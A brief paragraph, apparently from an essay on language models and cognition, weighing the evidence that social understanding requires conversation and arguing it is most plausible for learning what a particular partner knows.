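Evidence for the claim that social understanding requires conversation is mixed. Models can answer many questions about beliefs and norms without having learned about them as children do. The claim still looks most plausible for working with a partner, because a model has to find out what that particular person knows and can't learn this from text written beforehand.
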